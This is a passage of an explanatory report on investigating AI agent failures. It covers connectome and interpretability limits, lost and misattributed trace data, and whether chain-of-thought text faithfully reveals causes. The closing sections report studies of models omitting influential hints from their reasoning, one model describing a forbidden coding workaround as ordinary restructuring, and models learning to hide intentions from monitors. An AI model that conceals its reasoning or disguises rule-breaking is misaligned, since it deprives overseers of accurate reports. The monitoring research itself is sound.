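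They ran the search twice. The second time, they supplied the circuit's wiring diagram, which shows which units connect but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The table compares the best-scoring model from each run.

| | Without wiring diagram | With wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, new motion | 0.140 | 0.00027 |
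| Error in connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |

The first model's predictions were almost perfect until the stripes moved in a new way, when its error grew more than 2,500-fold. It was an extreme case, since the 50 best models from the same search had a median error of only 0.008 on new motion. But their median error in the connections was 7.58, nearly as bad as the first model's. The search had therefore found many models that predicted accurately but had the wrong mechanism.

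In the true circuit, one brain region responds to signals from the region before it. The best model from the first search largely left out these connections and had the later region's units drive one another instead. It replaced sensory processing with internal memory, much as the models of the feedforward chain had, although this time the recording included every unit.

With the wiring diagram, the search recovered which connections excite, which inhibit, and roughly how strong each one is. It had to infer these signs and strengths from the recordings. But part of the 30-fold improvement came from the diagram itself, which showed that the units in the second region don't connect to one another and so ruled out the first model's main mistake in advance.

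*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* found a similar benefit in simulated networks, including two based on the wiring of fruit flies. Knowing the wiring made it possible to infer the activity of unrecorded neurons from a small number of recorded ones, with accuracy well above chance.

Lueckmann and colleagues also tested the true equations of their circuit without the visual input. The equations did worse than a baseline that carried the average of recent activity forward, because the simulated activity died away without the stripes that had sustained it in the real recordings. Anyone who ranked explanations by how well they fitted a record without inputs would therefore have rejected the correct one.

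An agent system's code and configuration can show how its components are connected. If the code gives the refund tool no way to pass a customer reference to the resolver, an investigator can rule out any explanation that depends on that transfer, however well it fits the log.

### A chip with nothing missing

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and Atari's game console used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. The simulation based on that reconstruction gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment.

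Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviors and applied standard neuroscience methods. One of these is the lesion study, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

| Effect of removing a transistor | Transistors |
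|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 |

Disabling some of the 385 transistors stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to label a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the usual logic of lesion studies would. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Each of the ones that stopped a single game belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and that game's code happens to depend on it while the code for the other two doesn't. A fourth game might well need the same transistor.

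The experiment was sound, since Donkey Kong does fail without that transistor. The mistake is to assume that a part explains a behavior because the behavior needs it. Engineers at the support desk could make the same mistake by switching off the update tool, seeing that no address reaches the wrong customer's record, and blaming the tool. The fault would still be the choice of `lopez-2` at step 2.

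Other methods gave similarly doubtful results. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip physically has only one. Jonas and Kording concluded that researchers using these methods would not understand the chip even with unlimited data.

A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain, which is noisier, has more redundancy, and may suit these methods better. Jonas and Kording acknowledge many differences between the two but argue that most of them should make the chip easier to analyze. They also point out that if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game, removing transistors could have shown which ones that operation needs.

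### False connections in complete recordings

If the analyst's model of the neurons is right, recording a hidden common cause removes the false connection it creates, as in the earlier three-unit example. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) showed that when the model is wrong, even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell tend to find connections between neurons that are strongly correlated but not connected.

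A small change to the three-unit circuit shows how this can happen. As before, $Z$ drives $X$ after one step and $Y$ after two, and $X$ and $Y$ are not connected. This time $Z$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the other two units respond only when it reaches 2. Let $g(Z)$ be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise:

$$X_t = g(Z_{t-1}) + e_t, \qquad Y_t = g(Z_{t-2}) + f_t$$

Suppose the noise in $X$ has a variance of $1/18$. The analyst records all three units but assumes that neurons respond in proportion to their input, and so predicts $Y_t$ from a weight $b_X$ on $X_{t-1}$ and a weight $b_Z$ on $Z_{t-2}$. The best weights satisfy

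$$\tfrac{5}{18} b_X + \tfrac{1}{3} b_Z = \tfrac{2}{9}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3} b_X + \tfrac{2}{3} b_Z = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The solution is $b_X = 1/2$ and $b_Z = 1/4$. The analyst finds a connection of strength 0.5 from $X$ to $Y$ where none exists, and no amount of data will remove it. The units respond to $Z$ with a threshold, which a straight line can't capture. $X$ has the same threshold as $Y$, so it carries information about $Y$ that the straight line misses. If the analyst used $g(Z)$ in place of $Z$, the weight on $X$ would be zero.

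Das and Fiete argue that some mismatch between model and reality is inevitable outside simulations. They recommend particular caution with strongly connected networks, where many neurons are highly correlated.

Their remedy is to suppress the network with a simple signal, which pushes it far from its usual activity, and to collect data shortly afterwards. This presumably helps because the neurons have had less time to fall back into their shared patterns. According to the Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling*, the method avoids having to stimulate and track many neurons individually. Medical Xpress's *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits are affected by systematic errors* (2020) quotes Das and Fiete comparing such data favorably with sophisticated algorithms applied to a network in equilibrium. They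 say only that the remedy "might ameliorate" the bias.

### Many explanations for one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a neural network has learned. Like Jonas and Kording, they can observe the whole system, because they can read and change the activation of every artificial neuron. An investigator might hope that this access would settle why an agent's language model chose `lopez-2`.

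Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's standards lead to a single explanation. They trained tiny networks on logical operations such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. An explanation has to state which algorithm the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

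The researchers searched one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and then interpreted the circuits' neurons as logical steps. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its steps. Neurons counted as a match only if replacing their activations with those from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

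Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they assign the network different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't bring it down to one.

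Language models are far larger than these networks, and nobody could list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why, though they don't claim that it must persist.

### Dead salmon

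An analysis may also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity, and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If none of 1,000 places responds and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 will still appear to respond.

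*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings about neural networks. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random connections, which have learned nothing. Correcting for multiple tests removes some of these results but not all. One such method is the probe, a simple program that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations. A probe can succeed on a random network because information about the words survives passing through random layers. Its success may therefore show only that the information was in the input.

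The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If $k$ of $B$ copies score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

One test compared probes on the trained version of BERT, an older language model, with probes on 100 random copies of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they did not beat the random copies by a statistically significant margin at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. But in another model, Pythia-160m, probes for the locations of named places clearly beat the random copies in the last layers.

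An investigator could borrow this test by running a diagnostic tool on traces of successful runs. If the tool reports a cause of failure in them as often as in failed runs, its diagnoses of the failed runs deserve little weight.

Random copies don't help when several explanations of a trained network fit. The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input $X$ to two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Removing either component alone doesn't change the output, because the other still produces it. Three explanations reproduce the network's behavior perfectly: it works through $A$, through $B$, or through both. A preference for simplicity rules out the third, which is the true one, and doesn't distinguish between the other two.

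The researcher can rule out both explanations by intervening on the network. If the researcher forces $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that uses only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only $A$. The right interventions are obvious in a network this small, but the paper acknowledges that finding them in a large one is an open problem. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting every remaining explanation rather than an arbitrary one.

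### The case for the methods

In one of several defences of mechanistic interpretability, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network which generalises to new data contains a unique explanation of its own behavior. They require a good explanation to match the network's outputs and also, in its intermediate steps, the network's activations at each layer. This requirement would probably rule out many of the 85 XOR circuits, which reproduce the output with most of the network removed.

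*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers this view by arguing that even if one true explanation exists, researchers still need evidence that singles it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also present the claim that people can understand the algorithms networks learn as a conjecture, not a result. Their case does show why interpretability may progress faster than neuroscience, since interpretability researchers can observe networks exactly and repeat experiments perfectly.

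Others expect better methods to solve the problem, and some already help. For example, limiting a probe's complexity keeps it from learning the task by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most of these improvements are statistical safeguards called by other names, and that researchers would do better to apply such safeguards everywhere.

The most practical defence is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method that tests explanations by changing a network's activations. Critics found that the method could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Its defenders replied that the explanations still let them predict and control what the network does. Both sides may be right, because they want different things from an explanation.

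That defence works for a failed agent if every explanation that fits the record would lead engineers to make the same change, because they can then make it without knowing which explanation is true. But suppose `lopez-2` appears both in intake's summary of the ticket and in a note from the memory store, and either alone would have misled the agent. An investigator who finds the summary has a complete explanation of the failure. The engineers correct the summary, but the next address change for this customer goes to the wrong record again because of the note.

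## Sampled, dropped and wrongly linked traces

Even when every component writes a span, the tracing software may lose some spans, attach others to the wrong parent or discard the whole run to save storage. The remaining spans can still look like a tidy tree of steps. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from microservices at large internet companies, which use the same kind of tracing as many agent systems.

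### Rebuilding a trace from its rows

Context propagation means passing a request's identifiers from one service to the next. In OpenTelemetry, these identify the trace and the calling span, which the next span records as its parent.

The same approach works for agents. The 2026 paper *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes a tracing layer that writes one span when an agent sends a message and another when the next agent receives it, and links the two. If a handoff doesn't pass on the trace identifiers, the second agent may start its own trace, which looks complete but leaves out everything the first agent did.

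The Chinese company Alibaba uses a more informative format, which Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, describe in detail. Every call has an identifier that spells out its position in the request. A service that received call 0.1 labels its own calls 0.1.1, 0.1.2 and so on. In a simplified version of this format, the support desk's address change might look like this:

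| Call | Caller | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Help page | Intake |
| 0.1 | Intake | Agent |
| 0.1.1 | Agent | Resolver |
| 0.1.2 | Agent | Update tool |
| 0.1.2.1 | Update tool | Customer database |

A simple program can rebuild the tree by collecting all the rows with the same trace identifier and starting from the shortest call identifier, here 0. It attaches each call whose identifier adds one number, and repeats until no calls are left. The next table shows what this program would build from damaged versions of the record.

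| Damage | Resulting tree |
|---|---|
| None | Help page → intake → agent → resolver; agent → update tool → database |
| Row 0.1.2 missing | Help page → intake → agent → resolver; database call unattached |
| Row 0.1.2.1 missing | Help page → intake → agent → resolver; agent → update tool |
| Rows 0 and 0.1 missing | Agent → resolver; agent → update tool → database |
| Agent labels both its calls 0.1.1 | Help page → intake → agent → resolver → database |

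Without row 0.1.2, the main tree shows an agent that looked up a customer and changed nothing. A program that checks the call numbers can detect the missing row, because call 0.1.2.1 can't exist without call 0.1.2.

It can't detect the next two losses. If the last call on a branch is missing, no other row refers to it. If the first calls are missing, the trace seems to start later, and Alibaba's traces can legitimately start partway through a request. In this example, losing those first rows would remove intake from the trace, and intake may have originally supplied `lopez-2`.

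The reused identifier is the most damaging fault. The update tool was called under the label 0.1.1, so its own call to the database is labeled 0.1.1.1. A program that keeps only the first row for each identifier drops the update tool's row and attaches the database call to the resolver. The resulting tree has no gaps, and it shows the resolver writing an address to the wrong customer's record.

### Broken traces at Alibaba

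Alibaba has published 20 million traces from 2021 and an estimated 13 billion from 2022. Huye and colleagues checked all of the 2021 traces and 12 hours of the 2022 traces against Alibaba's description of the format. In that format, the caller and the receiver should each write a row for a two-way call. The table shows the share of traces with at least one example of each problem.

| Problem | 2021 | 2022 | Likely cause |
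|---|---|---|---|
| One of a call's two rows is missing | 99.48% | 85.77% | Data loss |
| A call between two recorded calls is missing entirely | 35.23% | 11.42% | Data loss |
| A service name is missing | 94.2% | 67.05% | Data loss |
| An identifier has more rows than one call should produce | 30.16% | 6.86% | Reused identifier |
| The caller doesn't match the receiver one step above | 33% | 7.94% | Mostly reused identifiers |
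| Rows for one call name different receivers | 26.84% | 2.56% | Reused identifier |

These figures are approximate because the paper's text gives different values for a few of them, such as 42.18% instead of 30.16% for extra rows in 2021. The causes are inferred from the data and from Alibaba's answers to other researchers' questions.

The table's first row looks alarming but matters least, because when only one of a call's two data rows is missing, the other still shows who called whom, and the trace loses only one time measurement. Leaving aside such easily fixed problems, 58.32% of the sampled 2021 traces and 86.42% of the 2022 ones had a complete tree without any repair.

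Huye and colleagues' repair program, Casper, raised these shares to 83.82% and 98.6%. It works because the format records the same facts more than once. If row 0.1.2 is missing from the support desk's trace, the identifier 0.1.2.1 still shows that call 0.1.2 must have existed. The agent must have made that call, because it received call 0.1, and the update tool must have received it, because it made call 0.1.2.1. If several calls in a row are missing, the identifiers still show how many there were, but Casper may not be able to identify every service involved.

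For the reused identifier, Casper gives each of the agent's two calls its own label. It then attaches the database call to the update tool, because the row names that tool as the caller. But if the agent had called the update tool twice under the same label, nothing would show which call reached the database, so Casper would delete the database call and anything below it.

Even after repair, the shares of complete traces are upper limits, because a trace missing its first or last calls still counts as complete if nothing shows the loss.

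Discarding broken traces instead of repairing them skews the sample toward short runs, because long traces have more places to break. In the 2021 data, traces averaged 33.1 calls after Casper's repairs, but those that needed no repair averaged only 12.2. If each step's record independently had a 99% chance of surviving, 90% of 10-step agent runs would have complete traces, compared with 37% of 100-step runs.

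### Gaps at other companies

Meta's tracing system, Canopy, leaves gaps by design. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023) explain in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* that each service can set its own rules for which requests to record and how much data to write. A trace may therefore start deep inside a request, or stop recording one branch while the request continues. If the caller recorded sending a message but the receiver recorded nothing, Canopy adds a placeholder, sometimes unnamed.

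The researchers examined 6.5 million traces from one day and found that deep branches were the most likely to end early. In traces from a service that ranks items such as posts, 80% of the paths that reached the third level ended there in a placeholder. Most of that service's traces were too shallow to be affected, with an average depth of 2.3. Agent runs with many nested calls might be affected more often.

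Canopy also stops waiting for a request's records when none have arrived for a fixed period. If a request pauses for longer than that, its later records form a separate batch, and only the first batch triggers automatic analysis. An agent that waits overnight for a customer's reply could easily exceed such a limit, and the analysis would then cover only what happened before the reply.

Huye's doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss* (2026), compares traces from several companies. It defines a hole as one or more consecutive missing records on a path. Holes appeared in 41.21% of traces in one hour of Alibaba's 2021 data, 9.72% in one hour of its 2022 data, and 5.72% in data from Uber. Most of Alibaba's holes were a single missing call, but a trace with holes often had several.

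Neither company's reason for losing records is known. Huye suspects overload, in which case the missing calls would often be the unusual ones that an investigator most needs. This also makes it risky to infer missing calls from what usually happens in similar traces. In the 2021 data, about 60% of calls came from services that varied unpredictably in which other services they called. An agent that chooses its own tools would probably be at least as hard to predict.

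Traces are harder to repair in OpenTelemetry's format than in Alibaba's because each span records only its immediate parent. If the parent is missing, a program can detect the gap but can't tell how many calls it contained or where the surviving branch belongs. According to *Bridges as a First-Class Citizen for Distributed Tracing*, a page from Huye's research group, DOCC Lab, gaps often go unnoticed because nothing marks them.

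Huye proposes sending a compact record of a request's earlier steps with the request. A surviving span can then show which steps came before it, even if their own spans are lost. Because the record travels with the request, it disappears only if the request fails too. But the method can't restore the last call on a branch, which in an agent's trace is often a tool call, because no later span carries a record of it. The thesis measures the method's overhead but not yet how accurately it rebuilds traces.

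### Sampling before, after and within a run

Companies also discard traces on purpose. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one e-commerce system at Alibaba produces 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day. A pebibyte is about a million gigabytes. Keeping only some of the data is called sampling, and sampling methods differ in when they select traces to keep.

Head sampling decides at the start of a run, usually at random, whether to keep its trace. It takes few resources and treats successes and failures alike. But at a typical rate of 5%, an investigator has only a one in twenty chance of finding the trace of a particular failed run. All the services involved in a run also need to follow the same decision. If two services each kept 5% of requests independently, they would both keep the same request only 0.25% of the time.

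Tail sampling chooses which traces to keep after the run ends, so it can favor slow requests and errors. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods that look for unusual traces. Three of them kept over 80% of the abnormal traces but under 1% of the normal ones, which leaves an investigator with very few normal traces to compare with a failure.

A tail sampler can also miss the failure. It would probably keep the support desk's run, because the check at step 8 reported an error. Without that check, every step would have succeeded at normal speed, and the sampler would have treated the run as routine even though it changed the wrong customer's address. *Gleaner* (2026) gives a similar example from microservices, in which a conventional sampler would have discarded a trace that had a normal status and speed but contained a log message about a critical configuration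 error. *UniSage* (2025) describes how sampling logs separately from traces can preserve a slow request but lose the log messages that explain it.

Engineers often can't know in advance which traces they will need. On 25 March 2024, analysts at Alibaba wanted to examine particular requests from four days earlier, which nobody could have marked for keeping at the time. Over 30 days in which Alibaba combined head and tail sampling, an average of 27.17% of trace searches failed because the system had discarded the traces. (Wu and colleagues cite this as "up to 27.17%", but it is the average.) The figure doesn't measure how many diagnoses went wrong as a result.

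Huang and colleagues' alternative, Mint, separates what similar spans have in common, such as the form of a database command, from the details that vary, such as the customer's number. It stores the common pattern for every request but the details only for a sample, which cut storage to an average of 2.7% of the original. For the support desk, a pattern might show that the agent attached a customer reference and the update tool changed an address. But the reference itself, `lopez-2`, varies between requests, so Mint would lose it unless it had sampled that run.

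Wu and colleagues instead sample within each trace, keeping some spans from every run. A simple rule that kept only the unusually slow spans could make different requests look the same. In their example, one customer buys a comfort-class train ticket and another buys an economy ticket, and the function that creates the order is slow for both. If the sampler keeps only that span, an engineer can't tell which type of ticket each trace is for.

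Their system, Autoscope, avoids this by analysing the program's source code. If two functions always run together, a record of one implies the other, so Autoscope can drop one of the spans. It keeps at least one span from each group and prioritises spans with unusual durations. In tests on two demonstration systems, it removed 81.2% of the trace data and kept 98.1% of the faulty spans, while the best competing method kept 92.3%. Four automatic diagnosis methods also performed 8.3% better on average with its traces.

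Those tests used faults such as network delays and code errors. The source code usually doesn't determine which tool or customer a language model chooses, so Autoscope could infer less about an agent's run. Selecting for unusual durations wouldn't help with `lopez-2` either, since attaching the wrong reference takes no longer than attaching the right one.

### Keeping only the failures

A company may keep only failed runs to save storage. Suppose 100 of the support desk's 1,000 runs fail. A postcode checker appears in 80 of the failures, and an investigator who reads only those would naturally suspect it. But it also appears in 720 of the 900 successes, which is also 80%. A less common tool, which merges duplicate customer records, appears in 20 failures and 20 successes.

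| Tool | Share of failures | Share of successes | Failure rate with tool | Failure rate without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode checker | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Record merger | 20% | 2.2% | 50% | 8.3% |

The failure log makes the postcode checker look four times as suspicious as the record merger. In fact, runs with the checker fail no more often than runs without it, while half of the runs with the merger fail. Bayes' rule shows what the log is missing:

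$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{tool})}{P(\text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{tool} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{tool})}$$

The left side is how many times more likely a run is to fail when it uses the tool. A failure log supplies the top of the right-hand fraction but not the bottom, which is the tool's share of all runs. For the checker, the ratio is $0.8/0.8 = 1$. For the merger, it is $0.2/0.04 = 5$. (This still doesn't prove that the merger causes failures. Staff might use it mainly for customers whose records are already a mess.)

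A failure log can also make unrelated faults look connected. Suppose two independent faults each occur in 10% of runs, always cause a failure, and are the only causes of failure. Among failed runs, the first fault appears in 10% of those with the second fault and in 100% of those without it, because nothing else could have made them fail. An investigator could wrongly conclude that one fault prevents the other.

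A random sample of successes is enough to correct the comparison between tools. If the company kept one success in ten, it would have about 90, of which about 72, again 80%, would include the postcode checker. To estimate a failure rate, an investigator would have to count each of those successes ten times. Otherwise the failure rate for runs with the checker would seem to be 53% (80 out of 152).

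*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) describes a shared store in which agents leave notes for one another about a task. Its default setting, `failure_only`, records only problems, such as failed attempts, tool errors and abandoned approaches. This may be a sensible way to warn other agents, but anyone who later searched the notes for causes of failure would have no successes for comparison.

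### Loss in agent traces

No published study appears to have measured how many spans agent systems lose in production, or how sampling affects the diagnosis of their failures. A few experiments have tested related kinds of damage.

Zhu and Pu found that removing the links between steps did far less harm than removing the decisions. But they left the step numbers and the list of events visible, so a model could still read the steps in order. They also removed links without adding false ones. A wrong link, like the one that made the resolver appear to write to the database, may well be more harmful than no link.

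Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, hid a random 20% of the fields that describe the steps but kept the tree of steps intact. They then tested four diagnostic methods on the failures in Who&When. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and step fell by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The largest drops, of 10.4 to 17.2 points, were in naming the responsible agent in the longer records from hand-built systems. The average drop was smaller, at 4.7 points, when a filter first picked out the most suspicious steps and their neighbours. Missing data in real systems may do more damage, because overload and sampling rules don't remove it at random.

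A diagnosing agent can also lose data that the trace still contains. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) studied an agent that looks for faults in Linux traces. Over 720 runs, the software around the agent cut short 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (34%) before the language model could read them. The longest prompt filled only 5.75% of what the model could accept, so lack of space wasn't the reason.

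Whether the evidence survived depended on whether the faulty process started early or late in the trace, and the agent's accuracy followed almost exactly the same pattern. In one trace from a production system, the cut removed all 128 records of the fault. The agent could still find the right answer when it had another way to get there. Two of the seven agent frameworks in the paper's survey cut tool results in the same way.

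Companies are also starting to let agents decide which traces to keep. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes one that chooses a sampling method when a user asks for lower costs or when the volume of telemetry becomes too expensive. It handled 22 of 30 test scenarios correctly. But a sudden rise in telemetry can be a sign of an incident, so such an agent might start discarding traces that investigators will soon need.

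## Reasoning text and self-reports as evidence

When a trace has gaps, an investigator may be tempted to rely on the agent's own words instead. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigator can also ask the agent afterwards what went wrong. At the support desk, the reasoning at step 2 might read, "The ticket is from Lopez, so I'll attach `lopez-2`." This shows the agent's choice and what looks like a reason for it. Zhu and Pu's models never found the origin of a failure when the agent's choice was missing. The reasoning is also easier to follow than a tree of spans. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares such text to what a tutor might say to a student.

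A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so reasoning text written before an action can influence that action. But the network also does a lot of computation for each token, and the reasoning text doesn't necessarily describe it. The sentence about Lopez doesn't explain why the agent chose `lopez-2` over `lopez-1`. Perhaps `lopez-2` came first in a list, or intake had already put it in the prompt.

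An explanation requested after the failure can't have influenced the action. The model produces it in a new pass over whatever text the engineers supply, which may be the whole transcript or only their question. If they ask "Why did you pick the wrong customer?", the model may well apologise and offer a reason even if intake made the mistake. People do something similar. In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, cited in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), healthy people gave plausible reasons for their choices that didn't match how they had chosen.

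### Full, summarised and missing reasoning

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can store the model's full reasoning text, usually called its chain of thought. Providers of closed models often withhold this text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to governments, accredited researchers and similar third parties, but that wouldn't help a company investigating a wrong address.

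Many customers get a summary of the reasoning instead. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose the support agent wrote that two customers matched, that it was unsure, and that it would try `lopez-2`. A summary might read "Identified the customer and attached the reference", omitting the doubt that would have led an investigator to step 2.

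Anthropic wrote in 2025 that only about 5% of the reasoning from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was long enough to need summarising, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. The share could be higher for the steps that matter in an investigation, since hard decisions probably involve longer reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattack runs. A missing summary could mean that the provider hid the reasoning, that nobody stored it, or that the model wrote none. Software can at least label the reasoning text it does receive. Featherless' *API Reference* documents an agent library that gives provider summaries their own data type, so that nobody mistakes them for the raw text.

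### Testing reasoning text with hints

To test whether reasoning text reveals what drove a model's answer, researchers need cases where they already know the cause, which they can create with hints. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

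Anthropic researchers ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the amount of detail was not evidence that the reasoning was complete.

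Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint, down to 35.5% for the kind acknowledged least often. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

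*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares what models write in their reasoning with what they write in the visible answer. In 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, 55.4% mentioned it only in the reasoning, 0.5% only in the answer and 11.8% in neither, which leaves 32.3% for both. A company that stored only the answers would therefore have a mention of the hint in about 33% of these cases, compared with 88% if it stored the reasoning. (A model can mention a hint without admitting that it changed the answer, which probably explains why 88% is higher than most of Young's rates.)

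Disclosure rates also determine how much an investigator can learn from silence. Suppose other evidence gives a 50% chance that a note from the memory store led the agent to choose `lopez-2`, but the reasoning doesn't mention the note. Let $d$ be the disclosure rate, and assume that the agent never mentions a note that had no influence. The chance that the note was responsible is then

$$\frac{0.5(1-d)}{0.5(1-d)+0.5} = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

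This comes to 43% at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, 38% at Seed-1.6-Flash's and 9% at DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's. An investigator would learn almost nothing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's silence but a good deal from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's. The rates come from multiple-choice questions, though, and an agent's rate could be quite different.

Hint tests check for only one problem, in which the model makes up a justification for an answer it had already reached. Davies and Bearman describe two others. A model may need to write something to reach its answer even though the words don't describe the computation, or it may encode information in its choice of words. Researchers test for the first of these by altering or deleting parts of the reasoning, and for the second by paraphrasing it. In both cases, they check whether the model then does worse. None of the three leading developers publishes results for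 all three problems.

### Measurements on current models

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that hint tests mostly still work on Anthropic's newer models. According to the post, Anthropic has said in its system cards that they no longer do, and has given as one reason that a model that ignores hints has nothing to disclose.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, cover a wider range of tasks. A second model reads the record of a run and answers a question about it, such as whether a change the researchers made to the task influenced the result. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the decline came from shorter reasoning, some of it empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more.

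The problem remained in two tests. In one, on patients' opinions about health questions, a change the researchers made shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave a justification that looked independent of the change. Yet Astra cited the change in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which is a reason to store both the reasoning and the answer. In the other, a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to call it a way around the rules. An investigator who trusted Astra's wording could miss the decisive step.

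Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best of the models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

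### When reasoning text is more reliable

Researchers who value reasoning text mostly want it for monitoring, or spotting bad behavior across many runs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that developers train models on their final answers without directly supervising the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things a model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading the reasoning can be "far more effective" than watching actions and outputs alone. Even in the Astra tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that further training can make reasoning more informative, although it is unclear how well the gains would last through later training.

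Reasoning text is most trustworthy when the model couldn't have done the task without writing it, which is true of fewer tasks than it used to be. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solves half of the mathematics problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra solves half of those that take 30.9 minutes. Choosing between two customer references takes a person seconds, so a model like Astra could probably do it without writing anything.

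Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise certain content in a model's reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions and still misbehave.

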